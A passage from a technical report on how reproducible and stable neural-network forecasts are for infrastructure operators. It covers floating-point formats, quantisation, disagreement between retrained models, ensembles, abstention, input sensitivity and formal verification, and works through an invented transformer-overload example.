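These slowdowns matter to a company serving millions of users, but much less to an operator that forecasts a few hundred transformers once a day. If the nightly run takes ten seconds, even doubling that time would be harmless.

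### Sampling, compression and new hardware

Chatbot answers often vary by design. The software draws each token at random according to its probability, rather than always taking the most probable one. Some forecasting models also draw random scenarios to estimate a range of loads. These results are easy to reproduce if the software records the random seed. LMSYS added a seed for each request, so that the same input and seed always produce the same sample. Randomness in training is a separate issue, since it produces a different model.

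Compression also changes the model. The usual method, quantisation, stores weights in fewer bits, often as 8-bit integers, to save memory and time. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 2026) measured the effect on image classifiers running on Raspberry Pis, which are small, cheap computers. Quantisation changed the label on 27 of 1,000 images (2.7%) in a small network, and on 8.0% and 6.8% of images in two larger ones. In the small network, the changes were mostly on images where the original model had low confidence.

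But the quantised networks gave identical outputs on every device tested. Adding integers is exact as long as the total stays within range, so the order of addition doesn't matter. Some Intel-type processors, however, cap large intermediate totals, which makes the order matter even for integers. Quantisation can make a model more repeatable, but it can also make the model disagree with the version that engineers approved, so an operator should test the quantised version itself.

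Moving an uncompressed model to different hardware can also change its output. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra cite earlier work in which one network, run on 75 Intel-type platforms, produced up to 26 distinct sets of outputs. Changing only the number format can change a language model's answers. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) got identical answers when they repeated a run in the same format, either BF16 or FP16, but 49% to 100% of answers differed between the two formats, depending on the model and task. In a sample of 100 mathematics questions, 59 answers diverged, and for 30 of those the model's top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16. An operator's model could therefore pass every repeat test and still fail to reproduce a logged answer on a backup server that uses the other format.

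### Small forecasting and fault-detection networks

Most of these measurements come from language models, and Yuan and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other kinds of network. Every neural network adds up rounded numbers, so the same mechanism applies, but the effect is probably smaller in a small network, which does fewer additions and makes far fewer decisions.

The closest evidence comes from Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's small classifier. Running it in FP32 with two different back ends (the software that carries out the arithmetic) changed the last digits of the outputs for all 1,000 images but none of the labels. The outputs agreed on an average of 15 of the 23 binary digits. Two load forecasts near 20 MVA that agreed that closely would differ by less than 0.0005 MVA. The outputs for the worst image agreed on only 3 digits, which could mean a difference of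 up to 2 MVA in a load forecast. This worst case may not apply to a forecast of 20 MVA, because a classifier's scores can be close to zero, where a tiny change affects many digits, but the operator would need to measure it. *Numerical Stability of DeepGOPlus Inference* (2022) also reports reassuring results. A network that predicts what proteins do did not amplify rounding errors, and it gave identical results on repeated runs once the researchers had removed variation from multithreading and a companion program.

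Suppose, hypothetically, that the operator's 300 transformers, all rated at 20 MVA, need about 110,000 forecasts a year, and that a tenth of these are spread evenly between 19 and 21 MVA. A difference of 0.0005 MVA could then change at most five or six alarms a year. In BF16, a difference of one step, or 0.125 MVA, could change up to about 1,400. These counts overstate the safety risk, because in each case the forecast was already very close to the rating. An operator with a small network can avoid most of the problem by using FP32, although none of this evidence comes from load forecasting or fault detection in infrastructure.

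### Identical bits or agreement within a tolerance

An operator can define repeatability as a bit-exact match, in which every binary digit of the output is the same, or as agreement within a stated tolerance, such as 0.001 MVA.

Bit-exact repeatability is more useful to an investigator because any difference is a clue. If the model has always reproduced its logged forecasts exactly and now doesn't, someone has changed the log, input, weights, software or hardware. But the operator has to preserve the original set-up, including the batch size, perhaps for years after the supplier stops supporting the chip.

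A tolerance still works after a change of hardware, but it can hide small faults and doesn't guarantee the same decision. Forecasts of 19.9998 and 20.0003 MVA agree to within 0.001 MVA, yet only one raises the alarm, so the operator needs to compare the alarms as well as the forecasts. It should also base the tolerance on measured variation. For the overheated transformer, the logged forecast was 19.99 MVA and the rerun gave 20.01. In FP16, neighbouring values are 0.016 MVA apart, so rounding could easily explain the difference. In FP32, the difference is about 10,000 times the spacing between neighbouring values, and the investigator should first suspect an altered log or an incomplete input. The rerun would pass a tolerance of 0.02 MVA in either case.

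For a language model, the tolerance has to apply to what the answer does, because a small difference in wording has no obvious numerical size. Du and colleagues compared programs that one model wrote when run in BF16 and in FP16. Only 26.2% were identical, but 97.6% had the same result when tested. The same model was less consistent on mathematics, where changing the number format altered whether the final answer was correct on 19% of questions.

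Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, propose that developers fix the seeds and software versions for a baseline test, then measure how much the results vary under realistic conditions. They argue against equating reproducibility with identical bits. This makes sense for standards that must cover every kind of AI, including systems on busy shared servers. But a small forecasting network on dedicated hardware can often produce identical bits with little extra effort, so its operator could require them on the original platform and accept differences within a measured tolerance everywhere else.

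For either approach, the operator needs to keep the weights, inputs and software version, and also log the number format, batch size, random seed, chip and software back end. The log should record the back end that actually ran, because it may not be the one the operator chose. In one of Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's early experiments, the software used a different back end from the one they had chosen and gave no error message.

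## Retrained and updated models that disagree

An operator that keeps the old weights can rerun last year's model, but it can't keep using that model forever. Loads change as customers buy heat pumps and electric cars, so the operator retrains the model on newer data or installs a supplier's update. The new model can disagree with the old one about particular transformers even when both are equally accurate. Operators can reduce this disagreement, mostly by training several neural networks and combining their predictions. This takes more computing time and sometimes leaves cases without a prediction.

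### Why the same design gives a different model

If the operator trains its network twice and changes only the random seed, the two runs start with different weights and see the past days in a different order. Each correction to the weights depends on all the earlier ones, so small differences at the start can lead to very different weights at the end. Using the same seed does not always prevent this, because rounding can also differ between runs.

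In practice the training data usually change too, as the operator adds last month's records, corrects a faulty meter reading, or sets aside different days for testing.

This matters because many different solutions usually fit the past data well. Suppose, in the invented example, that one transformer's peak load was 15 MVA on every mild day and 20.5 MVA on every severely cold day, and that all the severely cold days were weekdays. Network C learns that severe cold adds 5.5 MVA on any day. Network D learns that it adds 5.5 MVA on weekdays but only 2 MVA at weekends. Both fit the past data perfectly. On the first severely cold Sunday, C forecasts 20.5 MVA and raises the alarm, while D forecasts 17 MVA and does not. Testing on data from the same winters would not have revealed this difference, because those winters had no severely cold weekend days.

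Researchers call this underspecification. The data and the training procedure allow several answers, and an arbitrary choice such as the seed determines which one the operator gets. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) credit D'Amour and colleagues with proposing in 2020 that underspecification explains why models that fit the same data about equally well make conflicting predictions.

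If the operator trains with seed 1 every time and uses deterministic software, it will get the same weights from the same data, which is useful for an audit. But the forecast for a cold Sunday will still depend on the arbitrary choice of seed. When the operator adds a month of data, the training order of the past days also changes, and seed 1 may lead to a quite different solution.

### Counting the cases that change

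The simplest measure is the disagreement rate, which engineers also call churn when one model replaces another. Wang, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of the Ensemble*, defined two related measures for models that developers retrain periodically. For a test set of *n* cases:

- consistency = (cases where the two models' answers match) ÷ *n* = 1 − disagreement rate
- correct-consistency = (cases where both models are right) ÷ *n*

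Consistency counts a repeated mistake the same as a repeated correct answer, while correct-consistency counts only repeated correct answers. To see what happened to the other cases, the operator has to sort them into four groups. In this invented comparison, the approved model and its retrained replacement are both 95% accurate on 1,000 transformer-days.

| Approved model | Retrained model | Transformer-days | Result |
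|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 930 | Nothing changes |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Correction |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | New error, and a harmful flip if it creates a hazard |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | Old error remains |

The models disagree on 40 cases, so the disagreement rate is 4%, consistency is 96% and correct-consistency is 93%. Wang and colleagues regard a change from right to wrong as the most serious of the four outcomes. Their example is a car safety system that detects a distracted driver one day and, after retraining overnight, misses the same behaviour the next.

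The share of new errors equals the approved model's accuracy minus correct-consistency, here 95% − 93% = 2%, so an operator can calculate it from two published figures. Dividing correct-consistency by the approved model's accuracy gives Bansal and colleagues' compatibility score, here 93 ÷ 95, or about 0.98. Wang and colleagues also prove that correct-consistency can't exceed the lower of the two models' accuracies or fall below their sum minus 100%. For two models that are each 95% accurate, it must lie between 90% and 95%.

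Harmful flips need a separate count, because not every new error is dangerous. Suppose 17 of the 20 new errors are false alarms and 3 are missed overloads. The false alarms waste an engineer's time, but the missed overloads could damage a transformer. Those 3 harmful flips are 0.3% of all cases but 7.5% of the 40 overloads in the test set. The replacement might also catch 3 overloads that the approved model missed, leaving the total number of missed overloads unchanged. The operator should therefore report corrections and harmful flips separately, along with the net change.

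When there are more than two possible answers, the old and new models can both be wrong in different ways. If a transformer has a loose connection, the old model might diagnose an insulation fault and the new one a cooling fault. This counts as a disagreement but is neither a correction nor a new error, and it could still matter if the two diagnoses lead to different repairs.

### How often retrained models disagree

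Wang and colleagues measured this on two collections of labelled images and a set of questions from Yahoo! Answers. They trained each network on three successive datasets, each adding new examples to the previous one. On the image collection with 100 categories, a network was right 67.6% of the time on average. Two versions gave the same answer on only 67.2% of the images and were both right on 57.8%. So on nearly 10% of all the images, on average, a given version was right where another was wrong. Some of this disagreement was justified, because the later versions had more data and the last dataset included a category missing from the others.

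In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) isolated the effects of arbitrary differences in training. They trained 200 to 500 networks on each of seven datasets, mostly about credit and medicine. In one set of experiments the networks differed only in their random starting weights, and in another only in which single record the researchers left out of the training data. They then compared networks in groups of up to 24 and counted the test cases on which at least two members of a group disagreed.

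When 24 networks were trained from different starting weights, at least one disagreed with the others on 4% to 10% of cases in six of the seven datasets. In the seventh, a credit dataset with only 800 records, this figure was 57%. Leaving a different record out of the training data for each network caused disagreement on 3% to 6% of cases in the six larger datasets and 26% in the small one. Accuracy showed little sign of this disagreement. In one dataset, its standard deviation was less than 0.1 percentage points when a different record was left out, yet 6.3% of cases got conflicting predictions. A typical pair of networks would disagree less often than these percentages, which count a case if even one of the 24 networks differs.

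In the newest of these studies, Prastalo and Jablonka tested the effect of changing the whole training sample. They trained small networks to predict properties of molecules and materials, using nine datasets with 304 to 4,658 training examples. For each dataset they trained ten networks, each on its own bootstrap (a random sample of the same size as the original in which some records appear several times and others not at all), and compared all 45 pairs. The accuracy of two networks differed by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the dataset, but their predictions differed on 8.0% to 21.8% of test cases.

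On the three datasets where one answer was much rarer than the other, predictions for cases with the rare answer were two to four times as unstable as those for the common answer. In one of them, predictions changed between retrainings for 18.0% of the rare cases, compared with 5.2% of the common ones. Overloads are rare too, so an operator that reports only an average disagreement rate like those above could miss most of the instability that matters for an overload alarm. More training data helped somewhat but not reliably. On one dataset, the disagreement rate was 18.2% with 200 training examples, 14.9% with 800 and 16.1% with 968.

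The chemistry figures probably overstate what a routine update would do to the transformer alarm. Two bootstraps share only about 40% of the original records, whereas an operator that adds one month to three years of data keeps all the old records, which make up 97% of the new training set. The chemistry networks were also only 72% to 87% accurate, and lower accuracy leaves more room for disagreement. Two yes-or-no models that are each 95% accurate can disagree on at most 10% of cases. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical diagnosis, found that groups of more accurate models also agreed more often.

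The closest comparison for a load forecast is the three chemistry datasets where the network predicted a number. On those, two retrained networks differed by an average of 42% to 57% of the model's average error. If the same ratio held for a load forecast with an average error of 0.6 MVA, two versions would typically differ by 0.25 to 0.34 MVA. A difference of that size would change few alarms on transformers with plenty of spare capacity, but many on transformers that often run close to their rating.

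### Evidence from electricity

There is little direct evidence about retraining stability in infrastructure, and most of it comes from electricity. The most relevant study is *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* by Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026). They trained 19 kinds of neural network on 11 forecasting datasets, with ten seeds and several settings, and kept every model whose validation error was within 5% of the best. They then tested whether these models made the same forecasts.

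The models often disagreed. In one forecast of electricity demand in Queensland, 165 of the 332 models put the peak on the same evening and 167 put it on the following morning. In a forecast for New South Wales, they disagreed about the size of the peak, with predicted rises ranging from 1.2 to 10.9 times the typical error of a simple seasonal forecast. These two forecasts were chosen as illustrations, but the average gap between the earliest and latest predicted peaks was also large, at 30% of the forecast period on one electricity-demand dataset and 44% on the other.

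An engineer who shifts load in the evening needs to know whether the peak will come then or the next morning. The usual hour-by-hour comparison of two forecasts is a poor guide to whether they agree on this. Across the 11 datasets, Albini and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how far apart two forecasts were on average and how much their timing differed. The operator should therefore compare the quantities its decision depends on, such as the predicted peak and its hour.

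The models differed in design and settings as well as in seed, so these results don't measure retraining stability. The gap between the two most extreme models also tends to grow with the number of models, whereas an operator replacing one network with another is comparing only two. The study shows that models with nearly equal accuracy can disagree widely about electricity demand, but how much disagreement retraining alone would cause is unknown.

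Other forecasting papers vary the seed but report only averages. *LeapTS* (2026) repeats training with five seeds and gives a mean squared error of 0.118 on an electricity dataset, with a 99% confidence interval of ±0.001. This is good evidence that the method's accuracy doesn't depend on the seed, but five models with the same average error could still raise different alarms. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) retrained five designs on four datasets with three seeds to test whether faulty sensors did the same damage regardless of seed. The results were close for 18 of the 20 combinations of design and dataset. In one of the other two, which used wind turbine data, the paper's measure of worst-case damage varied by 0.342 between seeds, compared with at most 0.118 in the 18.

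Measuring how much a design's predictions vary between training runs requires training it again, which incomplete reporting makes harder. Oviedo (2025), in *Short-Term Regional Electricity Demand Forecasting in Argentina Using LSTM Networks*, notes that an earlier study of a hospital's electricity demand gives too little detail about its network and settings for others to reproduce the results easily. None of these studies covers water, rail or nuclear systems, so operators in those sectors would have to test their own models.

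### How an ensemble reduces disagreement

For the transformer alarm, an ensemble could work like this:

1. The operator trains five networks, each with its own seed.
2. Every evening, it gives all five the same inputs.
3. Software combines the five forecasts, either by averaging them or by letting each network vote for or against an alarm.
4. The engineer sees the combined result.

The method used to combine the forecasts can change the decision. If the forecasts are 19.5, 19.6, 19.8, 20.4 and 21.2 MVA, the vote is three to two against an alarm, but the average is 20.1 MVA, which raises one. The operator should choose the method before testing and keep it afterwards.

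Voting reduces disagreement because an unusual answer from one network rarely gets a majority. Suppose each independently trained network gives the usual answer to a particular input with probability 0.9. The probability that one of two networks gives the usual answer and the other doesn't is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. A majority of five gives the usual answer 99.1% of the time, so two separately trained groups of five disagree only about 1.7% of the time.

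| Chance that one network gives the usual answer | Two single networks disagree | Two five-network majorities disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

Voting helps much less when the networks are almost evenly split, and at 0.5 it does nothing because neither answer is more common. The more common answer can also be wrong. If 90% of networks miss an overload on cold Sundays, a majority vote will miss it more consistently than a single network would.

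Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for averages. If each member of one ensemble is paired with a member of another, the difference between the ensembles' average outputs is never greater than the average difference within the pairs. This holds for forecasts but not necessarily for alarms. Suppose one ensemble forecasts 19.0, 19.0 and 21.9 MVA and its replacement forecasts 19.0, 19.0 and 22.1 MVA. Each pair of members agrees about the alarm, but the averages are 19.97 and 20.03 MVA, so only the replacement raises the alarm.

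Wang and colleagues averaged 20 networks, each with new starting weights and reshuffled training data. All three measures improved on every dataset. Each cell gives the result for one network, then for the average of 20.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Consistency | Correct-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 10 categories | 85.8% → 89.1% | 85.4% → 92.8% | 79.9% → 86.1% |
| Images, 100 categories | 67.6% → 75.6% | 67.2% → 85.7% | 57.8% → 71.3% |
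| Yahoo! Answers | 63.7% → 65.6% | 88.5% → 92.8% | 60.4% → 62.7% |

Training 20 networks takes 20 times as long as training one. The researchers cut this to between 3 and 5.3 times as long by saving several versions of a network during each training run and discarding the weaker ones. The resulting ensembles' correct-consistency was within about half a percentage point of the full method's. An operator with a small load-forecasting network may find even the full training time acceptable, and running five networks on 300 transformers each evening takes very little computation.

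Prastalo and Jablonka's results are less encouraging for ensembles whose members differ only in their seeds. On most datasets, averaging five networks trained on the same bootstrap hardly changed disagreement with an equivalent ensemble from another bootstrap. Bagging five networks, each trained on its own bootstrap, cut disagreement by 40% to 54% with no loss of accuracy.

Averaging cancels only the variation that differs between members. Suppose changing the seed gives a load forecast a standard deviation of 0.2 MVA, and changing the training sample gives it one of 0.3 MVA. If the two effects are independent, their variances add, so a single network's forecast has a standard deviation of √(0.04 + 0.09), or about 0.36 MVA. Averaging five networks trained on the same sample divides only the seed variance, 0.04, by five, which leaves a standard deviation of about 0.31 MVA. Bagging reduces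 both variances, which lowers the standard deviation to about 0.16 MVA. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) shows that bagging can also stabilise any regression method against changes of seed, as long as its outputs stay within a fixed range.

Bagging has an advantage in this comparison because both ensembles draw their bootstraps from the same original records. With enough members, the two ensembles would almost have to agree. A real update adds new records, which can move every member in the same direction. Resampling also can't supply information that the original records lack. If they include no severely cold Sundays, no bootstrap will include any.

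Prastalo and Jablonka also propose training two networks together, on different bootstraps, with a penalty whenever their predictions differ. With the same amount of computing as bagging two networks, this reduced disagreement by a further 45% (the median across datasets). Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points, but by 7.1 points on one dataset. The strength of the penalty also needs retuning for each kind of network. A setting that worked for the small chemistry networks reduced a large image network's accuracy by 26 points. An operator that cares about overloads would have to check that the networks were not agreeing more because they missed more overloads.

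### Leaving close votes unanswered

Ordinary ensembles give an answer even when the vote is three to two, and predictions with such close votes are the most likely to change after retraining. The selective ensembles of Black and colleagues abstain in these cases. They count the votes for the two most popular answers and calculate the probability that the same number of fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly. If that probability is 5% or less, the ensemble gives the more popular answer, and otherwise it abstains.

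This makes very small ensembles useless at the 5% level. Even a unanimous vote of five is not enough, because five tosses of a fair coin all come up the same 6.25% of the time. The table shows how many votes larger ensembles need when there are two possible answers, and the share of cases left unanswered in the experiments with different starting weights.

| Networks | Votes needed | Unanswered, six larger datasets | Unanswered, small credit dataset |
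|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Never enough | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 2.6% to 5.9% | 29.1% |
| 15 | 12 | 1.8% to 4.2% | 20.5% |
| 20 | 15 | 1.4% to 3.6% | 16.5% |

In the experiments, ensembles of ten or more networks never gave conflicting answers on a test case. The mathematical guarantee is weaker. For any input, the chance that an ensemble gives an answer other than its usual one is at most 5%. If each ensemble also abstains on 5% of cases, two ensembles could in theory produce different outputs on up to 20% of cases, including those where one answers and the other abstains.

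Abstaining reduces accuracy by less than the share of cases left unanswered, because an ordinary ensemble would have got many of those cases wrong. On the seizure dataset, ten networks left 2.6% of cases unanswered. Counting those cases as errors gives an accuracy of 96.0%, compared with 97.5% for an ordinary ensemble. The ordinary ensemble must therefore have been right on only 1.5 of those 2.6 percentage points, or a little over half. On the other datasets, it was right on between 44% and 58% of the unanswered cases.

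If the ensemble abstains on 5% of 300 transformers, the control engineer has to assess 15 extra cases herself each night, and many of them will be close to the rating, where she would most like help. The operator could treat every abstention as an alarm, which is cautious but produces more false alarms. A system that acts automatically needs a fallback, such as a simpler forecasting method or leaving the switches as they are.

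### Finding fragile predictions with one extra run

An operator that wants to keep its existing model can train a second one to find fragile predictions. It trains the same design on a bootstrap sample of the original training data and looks for cases where the two models disagree. An engineer can then review those cases, or the operator can record them as likely to change at the next update.

Prastalo and Jablonka tested this by ranking cases according to how much the retrained networks disagreed about them. With one extra training run, reviewing the top 30% of cases caught 48% to 83% of the changes between retrainings, depending on the dataset. With all ten runs, it caught 58% to 100%.

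They also compared the ranking with one based on a single model's uncertainty, which takes less compute. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when the model gives every answer the same probability. Across the nine datasets, the 10% of cases with the most disagreement accounted for 25% to 60% of all changes, compared with 21% to 47% for the 10% with the highest entropy. Disagreement did better on every dataset, though on one only by 30.0% to 29.1%.

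The paper attributes this advantage to a single extra run, but it reports the number of runs inconsistently. One caption says that a single run catches 58% to 100% of changes, while the main text gives that range for ten runs. The comparison with entropy may have the same problem, so one extra run could help less than these figures suggest.

A second model may add information that one network's confidence doesn't provide. A network's predicted probabilities measure its own confidence, and a different solution that fits the data equally well may give the opposite answer with equal confidence. Black and colleagues cite earlier work in which confidence did not reliably predict whether networks with different starting weights would agree. Networks C and D show how this can happen, because nothing would lower either network's confidence in its forecast for a cold Sunday. A second training run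 helps only if it happens to produce the other solution, and agreement between two networks is weak evidence that a third would agree.

### Matching predictions with different explanations

Some systems show the engineer which inputs mattered most to a prediction. These explanations can change after retraining even if the prediction does not. On a severely cold Tuesday, networks C and D both forecast 20.5 MVA. If the engineer changes the day to Sunday, C's forecast stays the same and D's falls by 3.5 MVA, because C's forecast depends only on the cold and D's also depends on the day of the week.

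Black and colleagues prove that, given a model that answers yes or no, another model can be built that always gives the same answers but responds completely differently to small changes in the inputs, except very close to the point where the answer switches. Many explanation methods rely on those responses. The saliency map, a common one, scores each input by how quickly the output changes when that input changes slightly.

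The researchers then compared saliency maps from networks that differed only in their starting weights. On the small credit dataset, two networks' explanations for the same applicant shared an average of 1.35 of their five most important inputs. One network's explanations for two different applicants shared an average of 1. Switching networks therefore changed the explanation almost as much as switching applicants. On one of the larger datasets, two networks shared more than four of the top five inputs. Averaging explanations across an ensemble made them more consistent, and adding networks to the ensemble increased consistency further.

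The experiments covered only saliency maps, so other explanation methods may be more stable. An operator that displays explanations in the control room should still compare both the explanations and the alarms before and after an update. If engineers have learned to distrust alarms that the system attributes mainly to temperature, a change in the explanations could alter their decisions even if every forecast stays the same. Investigators have another reason to want the old weights, because a replacement model could reproduce last year's alarm on a different basis.

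## Small input changes and successive forecasts

A model's inputs keep changing even if the operator never retrains it. Meters and thermometers have small errors, and new information arrives between forecasts. An operator can test how much the model amplifies small errors and, if the neural network is small, prove a limit on how much the forecast can change for any error within a stated range. Successive forecasts need a different test, because a good forecast has to change when new information arrives.

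### A limit on sensitivity

A requirement for input stability, which limits how far a small input change can move the output, usually takes this form:

change in output ≤ *L* × change in input

Mathematicians call *L* the Lipschitz constant. The smaller it is, the less sensitive the model.

In the invented example, suppose the forecast moves by at most 2 percentage points of the transformer's rating for each megawatt (MW) of change in the measured load, and the meter's error is at most 1.5 MW. The error can then move the forecast by at most 2 × 1.5 = 3 percentage points. If the forecast is 96% of the rating, a perfect reading would have led to a forecast of at most 99%, so the error can't have hidden an alarm. If the forecast is 98%, a perfect reading might have led to 101%, so the error could have hidden an alarm.

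The margin has to be larger when the operator compares forecasts based on two different meters. One meter could read 1.5 MW too high and the other 1.5 MW too low, so the forecasts could differ by 6 percentage points. A forecast of 96% based on the main meter therefore doesn't rule out an alarm based on the backup meter.

A model can be much more sensitive in some conditions than in others, so a single *L* for every possible input has to cover the most sensitive conditions and may be too large to be useful on an ordinary day. However, a single *L* lets the operator judge a forecast's safety margin from the forecast alone. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) applies this idea to networks that sort inputs into classes. Its program uses the output scores to work out whether any input change up to a given size could alter the class. The program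 is written in Dafny, a language that checks proofs about code, which reduces the risk that a bug produces a false guarantee.

### Noise, unusual conditions and attacks

The 1.5 MW limit applies to a meter that is working properly. A severely cold Sunday is a different problem, because the inputs are far from anything in the training data and the forecast should differ from a normal day's. A model can be very stable around those inputs and still be wrong, so the operator also has to test accuracy in rare conditions and set an operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to work.

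An attacker who keeps every reading within its normal error can still choose the most harmful combination of errors, which random noise would almost never produce. A proven limit covers that combination too. But an attacker who controls a meter has no reason to keep its error within 1.5 MW, and the limit gives no protection against larger errors.

### Random noise and worst-case search

The simplest test is to add random errors to past inputs and run the model again. It needs no access to the weights, so an operator can use it on a supplier's model. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) proposes a measure of this kind that suggests, with high probability, an upper bound on the model's mean squared error at a given noise level. The bound applies to an average over a dataset, so a model could stay within it and still make a few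 large errors.

The other approach is to look for the most harmful errors. Martinsen, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Vulnerability Measurement of Deep Learning Methods for Cyber Defense*, tried both approaches on a network that locates faults in a simulated microgrid, a small power grid that can run on its own. The network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons, and its 30 inputs were one second of speed readings from three generators. To look for these errors, they changed each input slightly, measured the effect on the output, then moved all the inputs in the direction that changed the output fastest.

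A little noise in the chosen direction did about as much damage as random noise. More noise in that direction did clearly more damage than random noise, although the network still classified most cases correctly at the noise level the researchers examined in detail. They also compared four network designs that were all perfectly accurate on clean data. Noise affected each one differently, and their accuracy on clean data could not have predicted the difference.

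Training on noisy data helped most when the training noise was slightly stronger than the test noise. The researchers also conclude that only the mean and standard deviation of random noise matter. However, they compared only uniform and normal noise, and neither resembles the errors from a meter that has drifted or stuck at one value.

Random tests tend to miss the worst case because errors in different inputs partly cancel. Suppose a forecast depends equally on 30 inputs, and each input's error can move it by up to 0.02 MVA either way. If all 30 errors push the same way, the forecast moves by 0.6 MVA. If they are independent and evenly spread over their range, the standard deviation of the movement is only about 0.06 MVA, and the largest movement in a million random trials would be around 0.3 MVA, half the true maximum. An operator worried only about independent noise could reasonably ignore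 movements larger than that, but not if the errors might share a cause, such as a calibration fault that makes every meter read high.

Engineers can rerun any harmful input that a search finds and add it to the training data. If the search finds none, a better search might still find one.

### Proving a limit

Formal verification proves that a model's output stays within a limit for every input in a region. The ISO/IEC 24029 standards and some aviation objectives cover this approach. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) describes the task as finding the worst output that any input in the region can produce, then comparing it with the required limit. Finding the exact worst output can be very slow, so many methods calculate a pessimistic bound on it instead. If that bound meets the limit, the model does too.

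Interval arithmetic, the simplest of these methods, tracks the lowest and highest possible value of every number in the network. The invented network in this example has two inputs, the latest load *L* (18 MW, with an error of up to 0.5 MW) and tomorrow's temperature *T* (4 °C, with an error of up to 0.2 °C). Its two neurons, A and B, replace any negative sum with zero, a rule called ReLU.

| Step | At the readings | Lowest | Highest |
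|---|---|---|---|
| Load *L* (MW) | 18 | 17.5 | 18.5 |
| Temperature *T* (°C) | 4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| A = *L* − *T*, or 0 if negative | 14 | 13.3 | 14.7 |
| B = *L* − 16, or 0 if negative | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Forecast = 6.1 + A − 0.6 × B (MVA) | 18.9 | 17.9 | 19.9 |

The forecast rises with A and falls with B, so it is highest when A is highest and B is lowest. That maximum is 19.9 MVA, which proves that no combination of errors within these ranges can raise the alarm. The proof leaves out rounding differences, so a proof used in practice needs a small margin for them. The proof also covers only the network's forecast, so the transformer may still overload.

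The bound is loose because the highest A requires a load of 18.5 MW and the lowest B requires 17.5 MW, and the load can't be both at once. In this region the network's output simplifies to 15.7 + 0.4 × *L* − *T*, so the forecast ranges only from 18.5 to 19.3 MVA.

If the load error can reach 0.6 MW, interval arithmetic gives a maximum of 20.06 MVA and the proof fails, although the true maximum is 19.34 MVA. The correct verdict is "unknown", because the method has found no input that raises the alarm. The operator can try again by splitting the load range at 18 MW. The calculated maximum is then 19.46 MVA in the lower half and 19.70 MVA in the upper half, which proves that the alarm stays off. Many modern verification programs split regions similarly, but a large network may need a huge number of pieces.

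### Results for power systems

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, presented what they believe was the first framework for verifying neural networks in power systems. Their networks classify a grid's operating point (its generator and load settings) as safe or unsafe. In most of their tests, "safe" meant the grid would stay within its limits after losing any one of a set of lines. Their method gives each neuron a yes-or-no variable for whether its sum is positive. A solver can then find the smallest input change that alters the classification, or prove that no change within a given distance does.

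They tested it on simulated grids. Engineers measure a grid's size by its number of buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. The input changes in this table are percentages of each input's full range.

| Grid | Hidden layers | Accuracy | Effect of small input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 3 of 50 neurons | 99.8% | For over 99% of test cases, no change of up to 1% alters the classification |
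| 162 buses, simplified physics | 4 of 100 neurons | Over 99% | The same |
| 162 buses, fuller physics and uncertain loads | 3 of 100 neurons | 90.5% | A change of 0.1% can mislead the network on 4.2% of cases, and a change of 1% on 31.6% |

Only 1% of the 14-bus test cases were safe, so a network that classified every case as unsafe would have been 99% accurate, which makes the 14-bus result less impressive. The figures in the last row cover only cases where altering the input made the network's classification wrong. The classification also changed in other cases, often correctly, because the new input had moved the grid across the true boundary between safe and unsafe.

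Size was the main obstacle. For the simplified 162-bus grid, the solver had not found an answer after 50 minutes. When the researchers set 80% of the network's weights to zero and retrained it, the solver finished in under a minute. On a smaller 9-bus grid, the same step cut accuracy from 98.3% to 97.8%. Adding 1,152 misleading inputs to the training data then raised accuracy to 99.5%.

The 9-bus grid also shows that a prediction can be provably stable and still wrong. The solver proved that the reduced network would classify a whole region as "safe", but that region extended slightly beyond the truly safe one.

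An operator with a small network would probably have time to run this kind of check. On the 9-bus grid, with two of the four inputs held fixed, finding the smallest change that would alter a classification took an average of 5.5 seconds on a laptop. At that speed, checking 300 transformer forecasts would take just under half an hour, though more inputs would make each check slower.

Later work has tackled larger grids. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) rewrote such problems, including the grid's physical equations, in a form that newer verification programs can solve on graphics processors. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) worked with grids of up to 793 buses. Their neural networks take the loads on a grid and predict the cheapest way to run it within its limits. The version that predicts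 the voltage at every bus has three hidden layers of 100 to 250 neurons.

Giraud and colleagues proved an upper bound on how far the predictions could violate each limit for any combination of loads between 60% and 100% of nominal, a much wider range than sensor error would cover. They trained a second set of networks with a penalty on this bound. The table compares the worst violation of generator output limits in 5,000 test cases with the proven bound, in multiples of a reference power.

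| Grid | Ordinary training: worst in tests | Ordinary training: proven bound | With penalty: worst in tests | With penalty: proven bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118 buses | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| 300 buses | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| 793 buses | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

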